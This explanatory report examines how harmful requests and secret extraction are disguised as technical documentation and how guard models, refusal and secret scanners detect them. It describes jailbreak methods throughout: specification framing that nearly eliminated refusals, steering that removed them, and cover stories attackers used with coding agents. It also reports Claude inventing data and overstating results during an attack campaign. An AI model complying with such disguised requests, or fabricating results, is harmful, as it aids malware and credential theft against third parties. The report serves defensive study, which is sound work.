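# Requests for harmful instructions or secrets disguised as technical documentation, and how they are detected

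## Documentation formats, safeguards and secrets

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write in almost any format a user asks for, including the formats software companies use for technical documents. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and businesses that build products on them often give them information to keep private. Documentation framing means presenting a request or an answer as technical documentation, whatever its content. Engineers do this every day for ordinary reasons, but it becomes a security problem when someone uses it to get harmful instructions or a password from a model that would withhold them if asked plainly.

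### Three kinds of document

An application programming interface (API) is the set of commands through which one program uses another, and an API reference describes those commands. Google's developer style guide *API reference code comments* requires a description of every class, constant and method, including each parameter, return value and error. It also strongly recommends a code sample of roughly 5 to 20 lines at the top of each page. Many companies write such descriptions in OpenAPI, a format that both people and software can read. In one sample from the OpenAPI Initiative's *Providing Documentation and Examples*, a volume control takes a whole number from 0 to 11, and a line of text explains that 0 mutes the sound and 11 turns on an overdrive.

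A runbook is a step-by-step procedure that operations staff follow to run or repair a system. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a template in *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023). It starts with a table for the runbook's number, description, tools, special permissions, author, date and emergency contact, followed by numbered steps. The same page describes a retailer whose staff wrote a checklist for changing a database's structure during software releases, with a section on what to do when a step fails.

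Configuration files hold the settings that a program reads when it runs, and a configuration snippet is a few lines of one, usually with a name and a value on each line. The Twelve-Factor App, a guide to building web applications, defines configuration in *III. Config* as everything likely to vary between installations of a program, including the credentials for outside services. A configuration file is therefore a natural place for a secret, which is a string that grants access, such as a password, API key, token or private key. The guide warns that developers can easily put these files into a shared code repository by mistake.

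All three formats use neutral names, named fields and sample values, but imperative steps belong mainly to runbooks. Microsoft's *Procedures and instructions checklist* tells writers to number the steps, use imperative verbs and omit unnecessary details. According to *Reference*, part of the Diátaxis scheme for organising documentation, a reference page should leave out instruction and, above all, describe neutrally.

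Documentation conventionally uses placeholders or invented values in its samples. Google's *Format placeholders* describes a placeholder as a descriptive word in capitals, such as PROJECT_ID, that the reader replaces with a real value. Google's *Example domains and names* tells writers to use fictitious domain names, email addresses and people's names in examples, or placeholders, instead of real ones. Readers learn to treat sample values as invented, and a real password in a sample looks just like an invented one.

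The other feature these documents share is that none has a place for the reader's reason for using it. A runbook states its intended outcome (the AWS template has a field for that), but not why a particular person wants that outcome. Reference material is even less tied to the reader's purpose. Procida (2026) writes in *Diátaxis* that it is "not concerned with what the user is doing", and gives the example of a marine chart, which a navigator can use to plot a course and a prosecuting magistrate can use in a court case. This is good for honest readers, but it deprives anyone judging a request of the evidence of intent that would help most.

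### What people seek, and who does the disguising

People who misuse these formats want either secrets or operational instructions, which are specific enough to carry out, unlike a general explanation of how something works. A runbook suits requests for instructions, a configuration file suits requests for secrets, and an API reference can contain either.

Harmful instructions and secrets have to be detected differently. No single string reveals that a set of instructions is harmful, so a checker has to read the whole text and work out what the steps would accomplish if someone followed them. The harm in a secret comes from one string, which anyone who copies it can use, even if the surrounding text is innocent. A model can reveal only secrets it has access to, often in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives the model) or in a file it can open.

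The disguise may come from the user or from a third party who never talks to the model. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening files and running commands, and it often reads documents that other people wrote. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in those documents so that the agent acts on them.

Software projects offer an obvious route for instructions disguised as documentation. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,303 "agent context files" from 1,925 code repositories. These files tell a coding agent how to run the tests, how the parts of the project fit together and what conventions to follow. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot load them at the start of a session and treat them as persistent context. The study covers files that developers wrote for their own agents and did not measure attacks, but it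 shows how much text already reaches agents as standing instructions. The files change through frequent, small additions, so an extra line from an outsider might not look odd. Only 14.8% of the files contained instructions about security.

When the user is the attacker, the disguise is in the user's own message, so a check that reads only that message could detect it. The same check would miss an attack by a third party if the user's request is honest.

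### The safeguards

Four safeguards can stand between a request and a harmful disclosure:

- Refusal is the model's own trained decision to decline: the model reads the request together with its other instructions, and it can withhold all or part of an answer.
- A prompt classifier reads the request before the model answers, and it can block it.
- An output classifier reads the answer without the request, and it can block the answer or mask part of it (an exchange classifier reads the two together).
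- A secret scanner reads text in search of strings that look like secrets, and it can mask them or raise an alert.

The classifiers are often guard models, which are separate models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Refusal is the model's own behaviour, while the other safeguards are added around it, so the order in a product can differ from the order above. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order in one commercial product. The guardrail first evaluates the prompt against all the policies that the customer has chosen. If the prompt fails, the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer from the model. If it passes, the guardrail evaluates the model's answer and delivers it unchanged, replaces it with a fixed message or masks the sensitive parts. The prompt classifier therefore runs first, and the model can refuse only the requests that the classifier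 lets through.

These filters did not always treat code as they treated prose. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) announced that the content filters in one service tier now detect harmful content in code as they do in ordinary text. The announcement also covers detecting answers that leak information from the system prompt. A customer who had tested a filter only on conversation would have had little reason to assume that it worked as well on code.

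Secret scanners can run at almost any stage. GitHub, the code-hosting service, scans a repository's entire history on all branches, as well as its issues, pull requests and wikis, and raises an alert in the repository when it finds a known type of credential. By then somebody has already written the secret down, so the alert can shorten how long the secret is useful but can't prevent the disclosure. The scanner described in ByteChef's *Secret Keys*, documentation for an automation tool, works much earlier, masking matching strings before the model receives the text.

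### One discount code in two forms

For example, an online shop might run a customer assistant whose system prompt contains a staff discount code, MAPLE15, and an instruction to keep the code private. The code stands in for a password or key, since anyone who has it can get the discount.

The assistant could disclose the code by telling a customer that staff get their discount with MAPLE15. It could also disclose it by writing a sample configuration file for an online shop that lists the currency, the delivery charge and MAPLE15 as the discount code. Both answers disclose the same secret, because the customer can copy the code from either one and pay the reduced price.

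The sentence labels MAPLE15 as a staff discount, which gives a checker evidence of a leak. In the file, the code appears where documentation usually has an invented value, and the values around it probably are invented. An output classifier without access to the request or the shop's instructions can't tell whether the code is real.

A developer building a shop might also ask for this kind of file and receive one with a made-up code in the same field. That file would look like the leaking one but do no damage. The format is therefore weak evidence either way, because secrets can leak without it and harmless files can use it too.

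Detection depends on knowing which string is private. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter that detects personal and other sensitive data in prompts and answers, in both natural language and code. In one AWS example, the filter finds a user name and a password in a sentence that asks for a login page, where the words "user name" and "password" appear next to the values. The built-in types in AWS's *GuardrailPiiEntityFilter* include passwords, Amazon access keys and card numbers, but not discount codes. General-purpose secret scanners look for known patterns or strings with high entropy (roughly, strings that look random), so they would probably miss MAPLE15 too, since it is short and contains an English word.

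AWS lets the shop add its own pattern for the code. An exact match would then find the code in both the sentence and the file, as long as the answer reproduces it unchanged. This doesn't work for operational instructions, because they have no single string to register.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a coding assistant receives 1,010 requests in an hour, and 10 of them seek something it should withhold. A detector flags 20 requests, of which eight are harmful (true positives) and 12 are harmless (false positives). It misses the other two harmful requests (false negatives).

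Suppose a detector screens 10 harmful items and 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 8 of the harmful items and 12 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 12 out of 1,000, or 1.2%.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision, though people easily confuse the two measures. If the harmless traffic grows to 10,000 requests while the harmful requests stay at 10, the same detector still catches 8 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless ones, which is now 120 requests. Precision falls from 40% to about 6%. A low false-positive rate quoted by a vendor therefore doesn't show what share of the alarms will be real.

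Measured rates can be much better than these invented ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports on classifiers the company built around its Claude models, chiefly to stop them from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, which Anthropic describes as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have succeeded. That 95% is close to the classifiers' recall on the attacks tested. The first version also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. A later version reduced this to 0.05% in one month of real traffic, or about 500 refusals per million harmless queries instead of 3,800. These are the company's own measurements, and they aren't enough to calculate precision, which also depends on how rare attacks are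 in ordinary use.

In the later system, a check that uses little compute screens everything and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate check. False alarms from the first check do less harm because they don't each lead to a refusal, so it can raise more of them.

### Why blocking the format fails

The crudest defence against documentation framing would be to block every request for documentation. Invented numbers can again show how many harmless requests this would block. Suppose 300 of the coding assistant's 1,000 harmless requests ask for some kind of technical document. Suppose all 10 harmful requests do too, which is the assumption most favourable to the rule.

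| | Detector above | Same detector, ten times the harmless traffic | Block all documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| True positives | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| False positives | 12 | 120 | 300 |
| Precision | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 1.2% | 30% |

The rule catches every harmful request but is useless, because it leaves 300 people with ordinary work to do without help. The real share of documentation requests that are harmless is probably at least as high as in this example. This estimate is based on what the documents are for, not on a count of requests. AWS tells its customers to write runbooks for routine procedures and rates the lack of them as a medium risk. Google tells developers to provide a complete reference for every API they document. Writing and reading such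 material is a large part of what people want a coding assistant for.

Perfect recall would not last either, since an attacker who learned of the rule could ask in another form. The rule may still be worth having in a narrow product. Customers of the online shop have little reason to ask its assistant for configuration files, so the owner would lose almost nothing by forbidding them. The rule would not stop the assistant from revealing MAPLE15 in an ordinary sentence.

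## How the form of a request changes whether a model refuses

A coding assistant can't simply reject technical documents, so it has to judge what they ask for, and the model can do this when it decides whether to refuse. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal rates for malicious-code tasks written as chat messages and as specifications, and found a very large difference. This suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on what a request would accomplish.

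### One task in four forms

The researchers took 104 tasks from RedCode-Gen, a published collection of requests for malicious programs. The tasks cover eight families, including ransomware and spyware, with 13 in each. The researchers gave every task to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest commercial systems.

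Each task came in four forms. Two were plain requests, one with words that name the danger, such as the type of malware, and one without. The other two presented the same program as an engineering specification, a document that sets out what a program must do, again with and without those words. The specifications followed the conventions of software documents, such as configuration fields and function descriptions, and told the model what kind of output to produce.

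The table gives the percentage of the 104 tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Plain request, risk words kept | Plain request, risk words removed | Specification, risk words kept | Specification, risk words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100 | 66.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.15 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.04 | 41.35 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 54.81 | 8.65 | 6.73 |

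Together, the five models refused 489 of 520 plain requests with risk words and 260 of 520 without them. They refused only 10 of 520 specifications that kept the risk words and 7 of 520 that did not.

Risk words only partly explain why the models refused. The models still refused half of the plain requests after the risk words were removed, so they must have recognized the harm from the rest of the text. Rewriting a request as a specification reduced refusals even when the risk words were kept, and including those words in a specification made almost no difference.

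Deleting the risk words from plain requests roughly halved the refusals, so the words do matter there. They may matter in specifications too. A specification is longer than a chat message, so any risk words make up a smaller part of it, and the models might have refused more often if the same words had stood out more. The study did not hold length constant, so its results don't rule this out.

Chen and colleagues also wrote 104 harmless plain requests and 104 harmless specifications, and the models refused none of them. Four of the five models therefore refused harmful specifications at nearly the same rate as harmless ones.

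### What the models wrote instead of refusing

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to produce the program. Chen and colleagues automatically sorted the answers into refusals, operational answers, partial answers and degenerate answers, in which the text breaks down. Mistral refused none of the 104 specifications without risk words, but only 47 of its answers were labelled operational. Another 53 were degenerate and four were partial.

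Writing requests as specifications changed the content of Qwen3's answers more than its refusal rate, so refusal rates alone would not show most of the effect. Among requests without risk words, using a specification instead of plain language cut the refusal rate by 37.5 percentage points and raised the rate of operational answers by 68.3 points. Qwen3 did not refuse 62.5% of these requests in plain language, but it gave an operational answer to only about 20%.

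Even an operational label doesn't establish that a program works, because the label is based only on the text. Averaged over eight models, the paper's attack framework, which automatically refines specifications before sending them, obtained malicious code that worked when executed in 28.91% of test cases. The models refused 10.31% of those requests, so in about 61% of cases they neither refused nor wrote code that passed the test. GPT-5.6-terra, one of the commercial models, refused one of 160 requests and produced 27 working programs.

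To pass, a program had to run to completion in an isolated environment and show the behaviour expected of its malware family. This is a much better measure of harm than non-refusal, but it probably misses some harmful answers, because someone who could repair a broken program could still use one that failed.

The eight models also differed widely in how often they refused. Kimi2.7-Code refused 74 of its 160 requests, far more than any of the small models refused when given specifications. The framework's results come from different models and a different procedure, so they can't be added to the table above, but they suggest that near-zero refusal isn't inevitable.

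### Measuring whether a model expects to write code

As a model processes a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can then average the points for each of two groups of prompts and find the direction from one average to the other. How far a new prompt lies along that direction is a rough measure of how much it resembles each group.

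Chen and colleagues estimated a direction for "code output expected" using only harmless tasks. They wrote 128 programming tasks and asked the models to implement, copy, explain or review each function. The direction runs from the average for requests that call for commentary (explaining and reviewing) to the average for requests that call for code (implementing and copying).

For example, suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and let the averages be (5, 2) for implementing, (5, 4) for copying, (1, 2) for explaining and (1, 4) for reviewing. The two groups that produce code average (5, 3) and the other two average (1, 3). These averages differ only in the first number, so the direction points along it. The reading for a request is the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and this direction, which can range from −1 to 1. A request at (3, 4) has a reading of 3 divided by 5, or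 0.6. If new wording moved the request to (4, 3), the reading would rise to 0.8.

The real tasks came in two layouts and four phrasings, which made 4,096 prompts for each model. The researchers calculated the averages from half the tasks and half the phrasings. They then used the nearest average to guess the instruction in each of the 1,024 prompts that shared neither a task nor a phrasing with that half. The guesses were right about 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. The hidden states therefore contain information about what kind of answer the user wants.

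On the 104 harmful tasks, specifications had higher readings than plain requests in all five models. The average increase ranged from 0.117 in Llama 2 to 0.493 in Qwen3 with risk words kept, and from 0.118 to 0.512 without them. Llama 2 had the smallest increase and refused the most specifications, but five models are too few to treat that as a pattern. Readings along a separate direction, which distinguishes implementing from copying, rose in some models and fell in others.

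These increases could come from the layout of a specification or from its demand for code. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues presented 16 harmless tasks as ordinary prose, as fields within a line and as fields on separate lines, and with each layout asked either for code alone or for code with an explanation. In ordinary prose, asking for code alone instead of code with an explanation raised the reading by 0.169 to 0.491. When the prompts asked for code alone, switching from prose to fields on separate lines changed the reading by between −0.010 and +0.025.

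A request in ordinary prose that demands code can raise the reading about as much as a whole specification does. The malicious specifications demanded only code, so their higher readings may come mostly from that demand and very little from their resemblance to a document. A runbook or an API reference need not ask for a program, so we can't tell from the study whether those documents would lower refusal as much.

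The control does not rule out an effect of layout on refusal. It used harmless tasks, which the models had no reason to refuse, and measured only how the models read them.

Distances between hidden states suggest that writing a harmful request as a specification doesn't reduce refusal by making the request resemble a harmless one. In all five models, deleting the risk words from plain harmful requests brought their average hidden state closer to the averages for both kinds of harmless request. Harmful specifications without risk words were further from those averages than plain harmful requests without them, even though the models refused the specifications less. For Qwen3, the distance to harmless plain requests was about 715 for plain harmful requests with risk words, 447 for those without, and 951 for harmful specifications without. Removing risk words and changing the form both reduce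 refusal, but they seem to affect the model differently.

### Whether the internal change causes the drop in refusals

A higher reading might be a side effect of the specification that has nothing to do with refusal. Chen and colleagues tested for a causal link by changing hidden states directly. For each model, they calculated the average difference in hidden states between specifications without risk words and plain requests with them. They then gave the model plain requests it normally refused and added that difference to its hidden states while it answered.

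Adding this difference to the hidden states eliminated all 293 refusals in this test, even though the user's text stayed the same. In four of the models, nearly all of the new answers contained recognisable signs of code, and in Llama 3 about 71% did.

Random changes of the same size sometimes removed refusals too, which weakens the result. The researchers tried eight random directions on Llama 3. Five left all 58 refusals in place, and the other three removed 1, 16 and 53. A random direction removed 42 of 63 refusals in Qwen3 and none in Llama 2. Disturbing a small model's hidden states can evidently break its refusals even when the change has nothing to do with specifications.

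The content of the answers is better evidence that the direction matters. With the specification difference, all 64 of Qwen3's answers were automatically labeled as code, while with the random change, 38 of the 64 were degenerate. The strength of the change also mattered. Doubling the specification difference in Qwen3 removed all 63 refusals but made every answer degenerate.

The direction that the researchers added also differs from the code-output direction used for the earlier readings. It contains every difference between the two sets of requests, including the missing risk words, while the code-output direction comes from separate harmless tasks. The experiments show that specifications raise the code-output reading, and that adding a different direction removes refusals. They don't show that specifications remove refusals by raising the code-output reading.

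To show that, researchers could let a model process a specification while holding its code-output reading at the level of the plain request. If refusals returned, that would be good evidence that the reading is part of the cause. In their analysis, Chen and colleagues write that causal mediation "remains unestablished", but their conclusion describes a "validated" mechanism in which the specification switches the model into a code-writing mode that overrides its response to harmful intent. The experiments support the cautious wording in the analysis better than they support the conclusion.

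The specifications differed from the plain requests in the role they gave the model, their length, their detail about the implementation and their demands on the output. All of these changed together, so the refusal results so far measure only their combined effect. Any one of them could account for much of the fall in refusals. Comparing plain requests that differ only in whether they demand code would isolate one possible cause, and testing a specification that asks only for an explanation would help to isolate another.

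Other research suggests how a model might recognise harm and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examines several small models, including the same versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At the end of the user's instruction, the models' hidden states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the fixed markers that follow the instruction, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, and the two groupings did not always match.

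*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation across five model families. It proposes that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the signal for refusal, while the signal for harm may remain. The code-output readings can't test this hypothesis for specifications because they don't measure recognition of harm. If the hypothesis is right, stating the same request more clearly might bring the refusal back. Chen and colleagues built a detector based on this idea.

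### Two explanations from 2023

Before the specification study, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had proposed two explanations for this kind of failure in *Jailbroken*, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They tested these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the success rates are now of historical interest.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a request can be written so that these objectives compete. When Wei and colleagues added instructions that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 25% of 32 harmful prompts. It answered none when they reversed the instructions, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

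Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training uses fewer and less varied examples than the training that gives a model its general abilities. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues tested this with encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely interpret them, and 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful prompts, compared with 3% when the same prompts were in plain language.

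Wei and colleagues also listed unusual output formats, including JSON, a common format for configuration files, among the cases that safety training might not cover. When an attack combined a style instruction with JSON, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of prompts and Claude v1.3 to 9%. The security firm HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that prompts resembling policy files got past the safeguards of models from eight developers, according to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*. The article gives no refusal rates.

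Each explanation fits part of the specification study. The competing-objectives explanation fits the code-output readings well, because a specification makes many precise demands, including one for code, and a refusal meets none of them. The control with 16 harmless tasks also supports this explanation, since the demand for code changed the reading and the layout barely did. But this support is indirect, because nobody has shown that the reading controls refusal.

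Mismatched generalisation is probably the more natural explanation of the refusal table. The models refused nearly all harmful requests in the form that a safety trainer would think of first, and hardly any in a form that safety training may have rarely included. They also refused less often when risk words were removed, which suggests that they had partly learned to refuse certain wording. The distance between the malicious specifications and both kinds of harmless request is at least consistent with unfamiliar input. However, Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' safety-training data with their specifications, so this explanation assumes that the training lacked coverage of that form.

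Both explanations may well be true, since a specification can be both unfamiliar and demanding, but they have different implications for developers. If the problem is a gap in coverage, adding harmful specifications to the safety training should help with specifications, though developers would still have to think of all the other forms a request could take. More examples may not be enough if the problem is a conflict between objectives, because the model will still learn to favor completing detailed tasks.

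Training a model to refuse one form of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of their other attacks succeeded. They argued that making models larger would not fix these failures, because size doesn't remove conflicts within the training objective, and more capable models can understand harmful requests written in more forms.

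### Cover stories and configuration files in real misuse

Researchers choose the prompts in laboratory studies, so these studies can't show whether criminals use similar ones. Investigations of real misuse show that some do. These cases usually combine a document with a cover story, which supplies the innocent reason that a technical document lacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats claims of an educational or research purpose as a case of competing objectives, because such claims strengthen the reasons to help.

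Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the clearest case involving a configuration file. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort money from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month. The criminal kept standing instructions in an agent context file called CLAUDE.md. In it, the criminal claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts and set out detailed attack methods and priorities for choosing targets.

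A real attacker put a professional cover story in a configuration file, and the agent did a great deal of harmful work with the file in place, but this doesn't establish that the file caused the agent to comply. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says that Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions. Nobody reported what the agent would have done with the same requests without the file.

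Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 that comes closer to a comparison. The firm Gambit Security investigated a suspected ransomware operator who also used Claude Code. During one intrusion, the model refused to continue after detecting that it was working on an organisation's live system without confirmed authorisation. The operator then repeated the request in a new session, claiming to have permission to test the target, and the model complied.

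The claim of permission may have made the difference. But the new session also removed the earlier conversation, which may have contained the evidence that led to the refusal, and a model can answer the same request differently at different times. Gambit's account doesn't show which of these explains the change. An honest security tester would also claim permission, and the model can do little to check that claim from the conversation alone.

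Gambit also investigated Zerofot, an operation that searched the internet for exposed credentials. Its operator built the main tool with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and told Codex that the work was for an authorised security competition. In about seven weeks, the operation collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials from 1,742 victims' systems. This is strong evidence of harm and of an attempt to mislead the model, but we can't tell from it whether Codex would have refused if the operator had described the work honestly.

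Configuration files can save criminals work as well as disguise their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume where the last had stopped. Influence operations reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Honest developers keep context files for the same reason, so finding one in an attack doesn't prove that someone meant to deceive the model.

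In one influence operation, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff on criteria that included political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. The neutral wording helped with this task, but Claude still refused the operator's most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

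These cases can't show how common such disguises are. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical misuse. A company also learns most about the attempts it detects. Outside investigators may know even less about how an attacker approached the model. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports on researchers who found an attacker's exposed server holding more than 13,000 files. They could see that Claude Code had helped with the operation, but they did not have the prompts and could not say whether the attacker had tried to deceive the model's safeguards.

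Even when a model complied, attackers did not always get what they wanted. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including claims to have obtained credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down, but they still broke into some important targets.

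A professional document can also be what the user actually wants, rather than a disguise. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that in May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. The application's formal style did not get the request past the classifier, but weeks later Claude was giving editorial help on write-ups of the work that described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't be certain what the research was ultimately for.

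## Why prompt classifiers miss documentation, and what restating the request recovers

A prompt classifier has a simpler job than the model it protects, because it only decides whether a request may go through and doesn't have to write the grant application or program. This should help against documentation framing, since a specification's demand for code should have less influence on a classifier that doesn't write code. But in the one published test on malicious specifications, some classifiers caught nearly all of them and others caught fewer than a third.

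### A score and a threshold

A guard model usually gives each text a score, then labels the text by comparing the score with a threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of safety checks for AI agents, defines such a check as one that flags an action when s ≥ θ, where s is the score and θ is the threshold. The miss rate (one minus recall) is then the share of harmful items that score below θ, and false positives are harmless items that score θ or more.

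Suppose a guard model scores a plain request for a malicious program at 0.9, the same request written as a specification at 0.4, and an administrator's honest request for a script that restarts a crashed service at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard blocks the plain request and the administrator's request but misses the specification. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the specification but still blocks the administrator's request. Raising it to 0.7 allows the administrator's request but still misses the specification. No threshold gets all three right, because the guard scores the harmless request above the disguised one.

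Ray applies a classical result in statistics to these checks to show that the limit is general. For any given miss rate, checks that use the same information about an item have a lowest possible false-positive rate, and no combination of them can achieve a lower one.

Keeping misses low can mean blocking many ordinary requests. Ray had Gemma 2 9B, a small general-purpose model, score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant in a document, all from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. When Ray set the threshold to keep misses at or below 10%, the check missed about 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. Ray had to choose a cautious threshold because there were so few harmful examples to set it with, so more data would probably reduce the number of ordinary tasks blocked.

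Scores also change when only the wording does. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded model answers without changing their meaning and gave both versions to six guard models. In one example, two polite refusals received safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 labelled the second unsafe. At least one rewording changed the label for 36% to 75% of the answers a guard had first rated confidently unsafe, depending on the guard, and for fewer than 1% of those it had first rated confidently safe. Several of the percentages for unsafe answers are round numbers such as 50 and 75, which suggests that there were few such answers.

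The experiment shows that a guard's output can change with wording that has no bearing on harm. However, it used answers rather than prompts, and rewording a sentence is a much smaller change than turning a request into a specification.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of an answer similar scores, which cut the average rate of changed labels by 45% to 81%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training data, such as legal language. On those styles, the larger Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian models changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" labels than before, but more of their confident "safe" ones. A guard trained to ignore ordinary rewording might therefore still react to the style of a technical document.

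### Training examples and harm categories

A guard model learns what to flag from labelled examples, and its developers choose which categories of harm those examples cover. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples from eight areas, including code generation and cybersecurity. It took its rules from over 150 published policies and paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topics.

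On the social media examples, the guards averaged 70% precision and 48% recall, so most of their flags were right but they missed more than half of the harmful items. Kang and colleagues found precision above recall in the other areas too. Half of the test items were harmful, so precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where a smaller share of items is harmful.

Performance varied widely between categories. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, caught 69.8% of the harmful cybersecurity items but only 7.5% of those in code generation. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, caught 86.2% of the cybersecurity items and 50.3% of the code items. The cybersecurity items concerned threats such as malware and phishing, and the code items concerned programs with security flaws or built-in bias. A specification for ransomware belongs with the cybersecurity items, while a configuration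 file that quietly turns off a security check is closer to the code items. A guard could miss that file even if the user described it plainly, because its training covered little harm of that kind.

Developers can widen this coverage. On 23 categories taken from Instagram's rules, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.294 for the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth. The score for cybersecurity rose from 0.472 to 0.797. The score for hate speech, a more familiar category, fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

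Ray also tested Llama Guard 3 on actions by AI agents, which its categories were not designed for. In a set of 60 actions selected for the study, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On the AgentDojo instructions, it flagged only 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the ordinary tasks. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content apply only partly to the rules an agent must follow.

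That explanation is plausible, but the samples are small (54% of 35 goals is 19). Also, some of the goals look like ordinary requests and are violations only because an attacker planted them. The guard was given only the text of each instruction, not its source, so no list of categories would have been enough to catch those.

A guard may also do well on a public test because similar prompts appeared in its training, and then do worse on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Just over half of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business, which is fairly similar to documentation framing. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. The most accurate guard overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%,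 while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

Part of this fall comes from the mix of prompts in Young's test. By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that allowed everything would have scored 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. But the mix can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's fall, because its scores mean it caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

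The remaining gap has two possible causes, which the test doesn't separate. The guards may have been trained on the public prompts, or professional framing may be harder to recognise whether or not a prompt is new. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A small detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts because it caught none of the harmful ones.

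Guard models are often language models themselves, and they can fail in the same way as the model they protect. In Young's test, two guards sometimes wrote harmful content instead of labelling the prompt. One was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had performed best on the new prompts.

### The text around a request

A technical document surrounds a request with a lot of neutral text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such text can change a guard's verdict on the same request. The paper studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Five models acting as guards classified 6,795 harmful questions, each with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages.

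The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the guard passed a harmful question that it had caught before.

Adding a single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and going from one to ten caused few more. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though for most guards the effect was smaller than with relevant ones.

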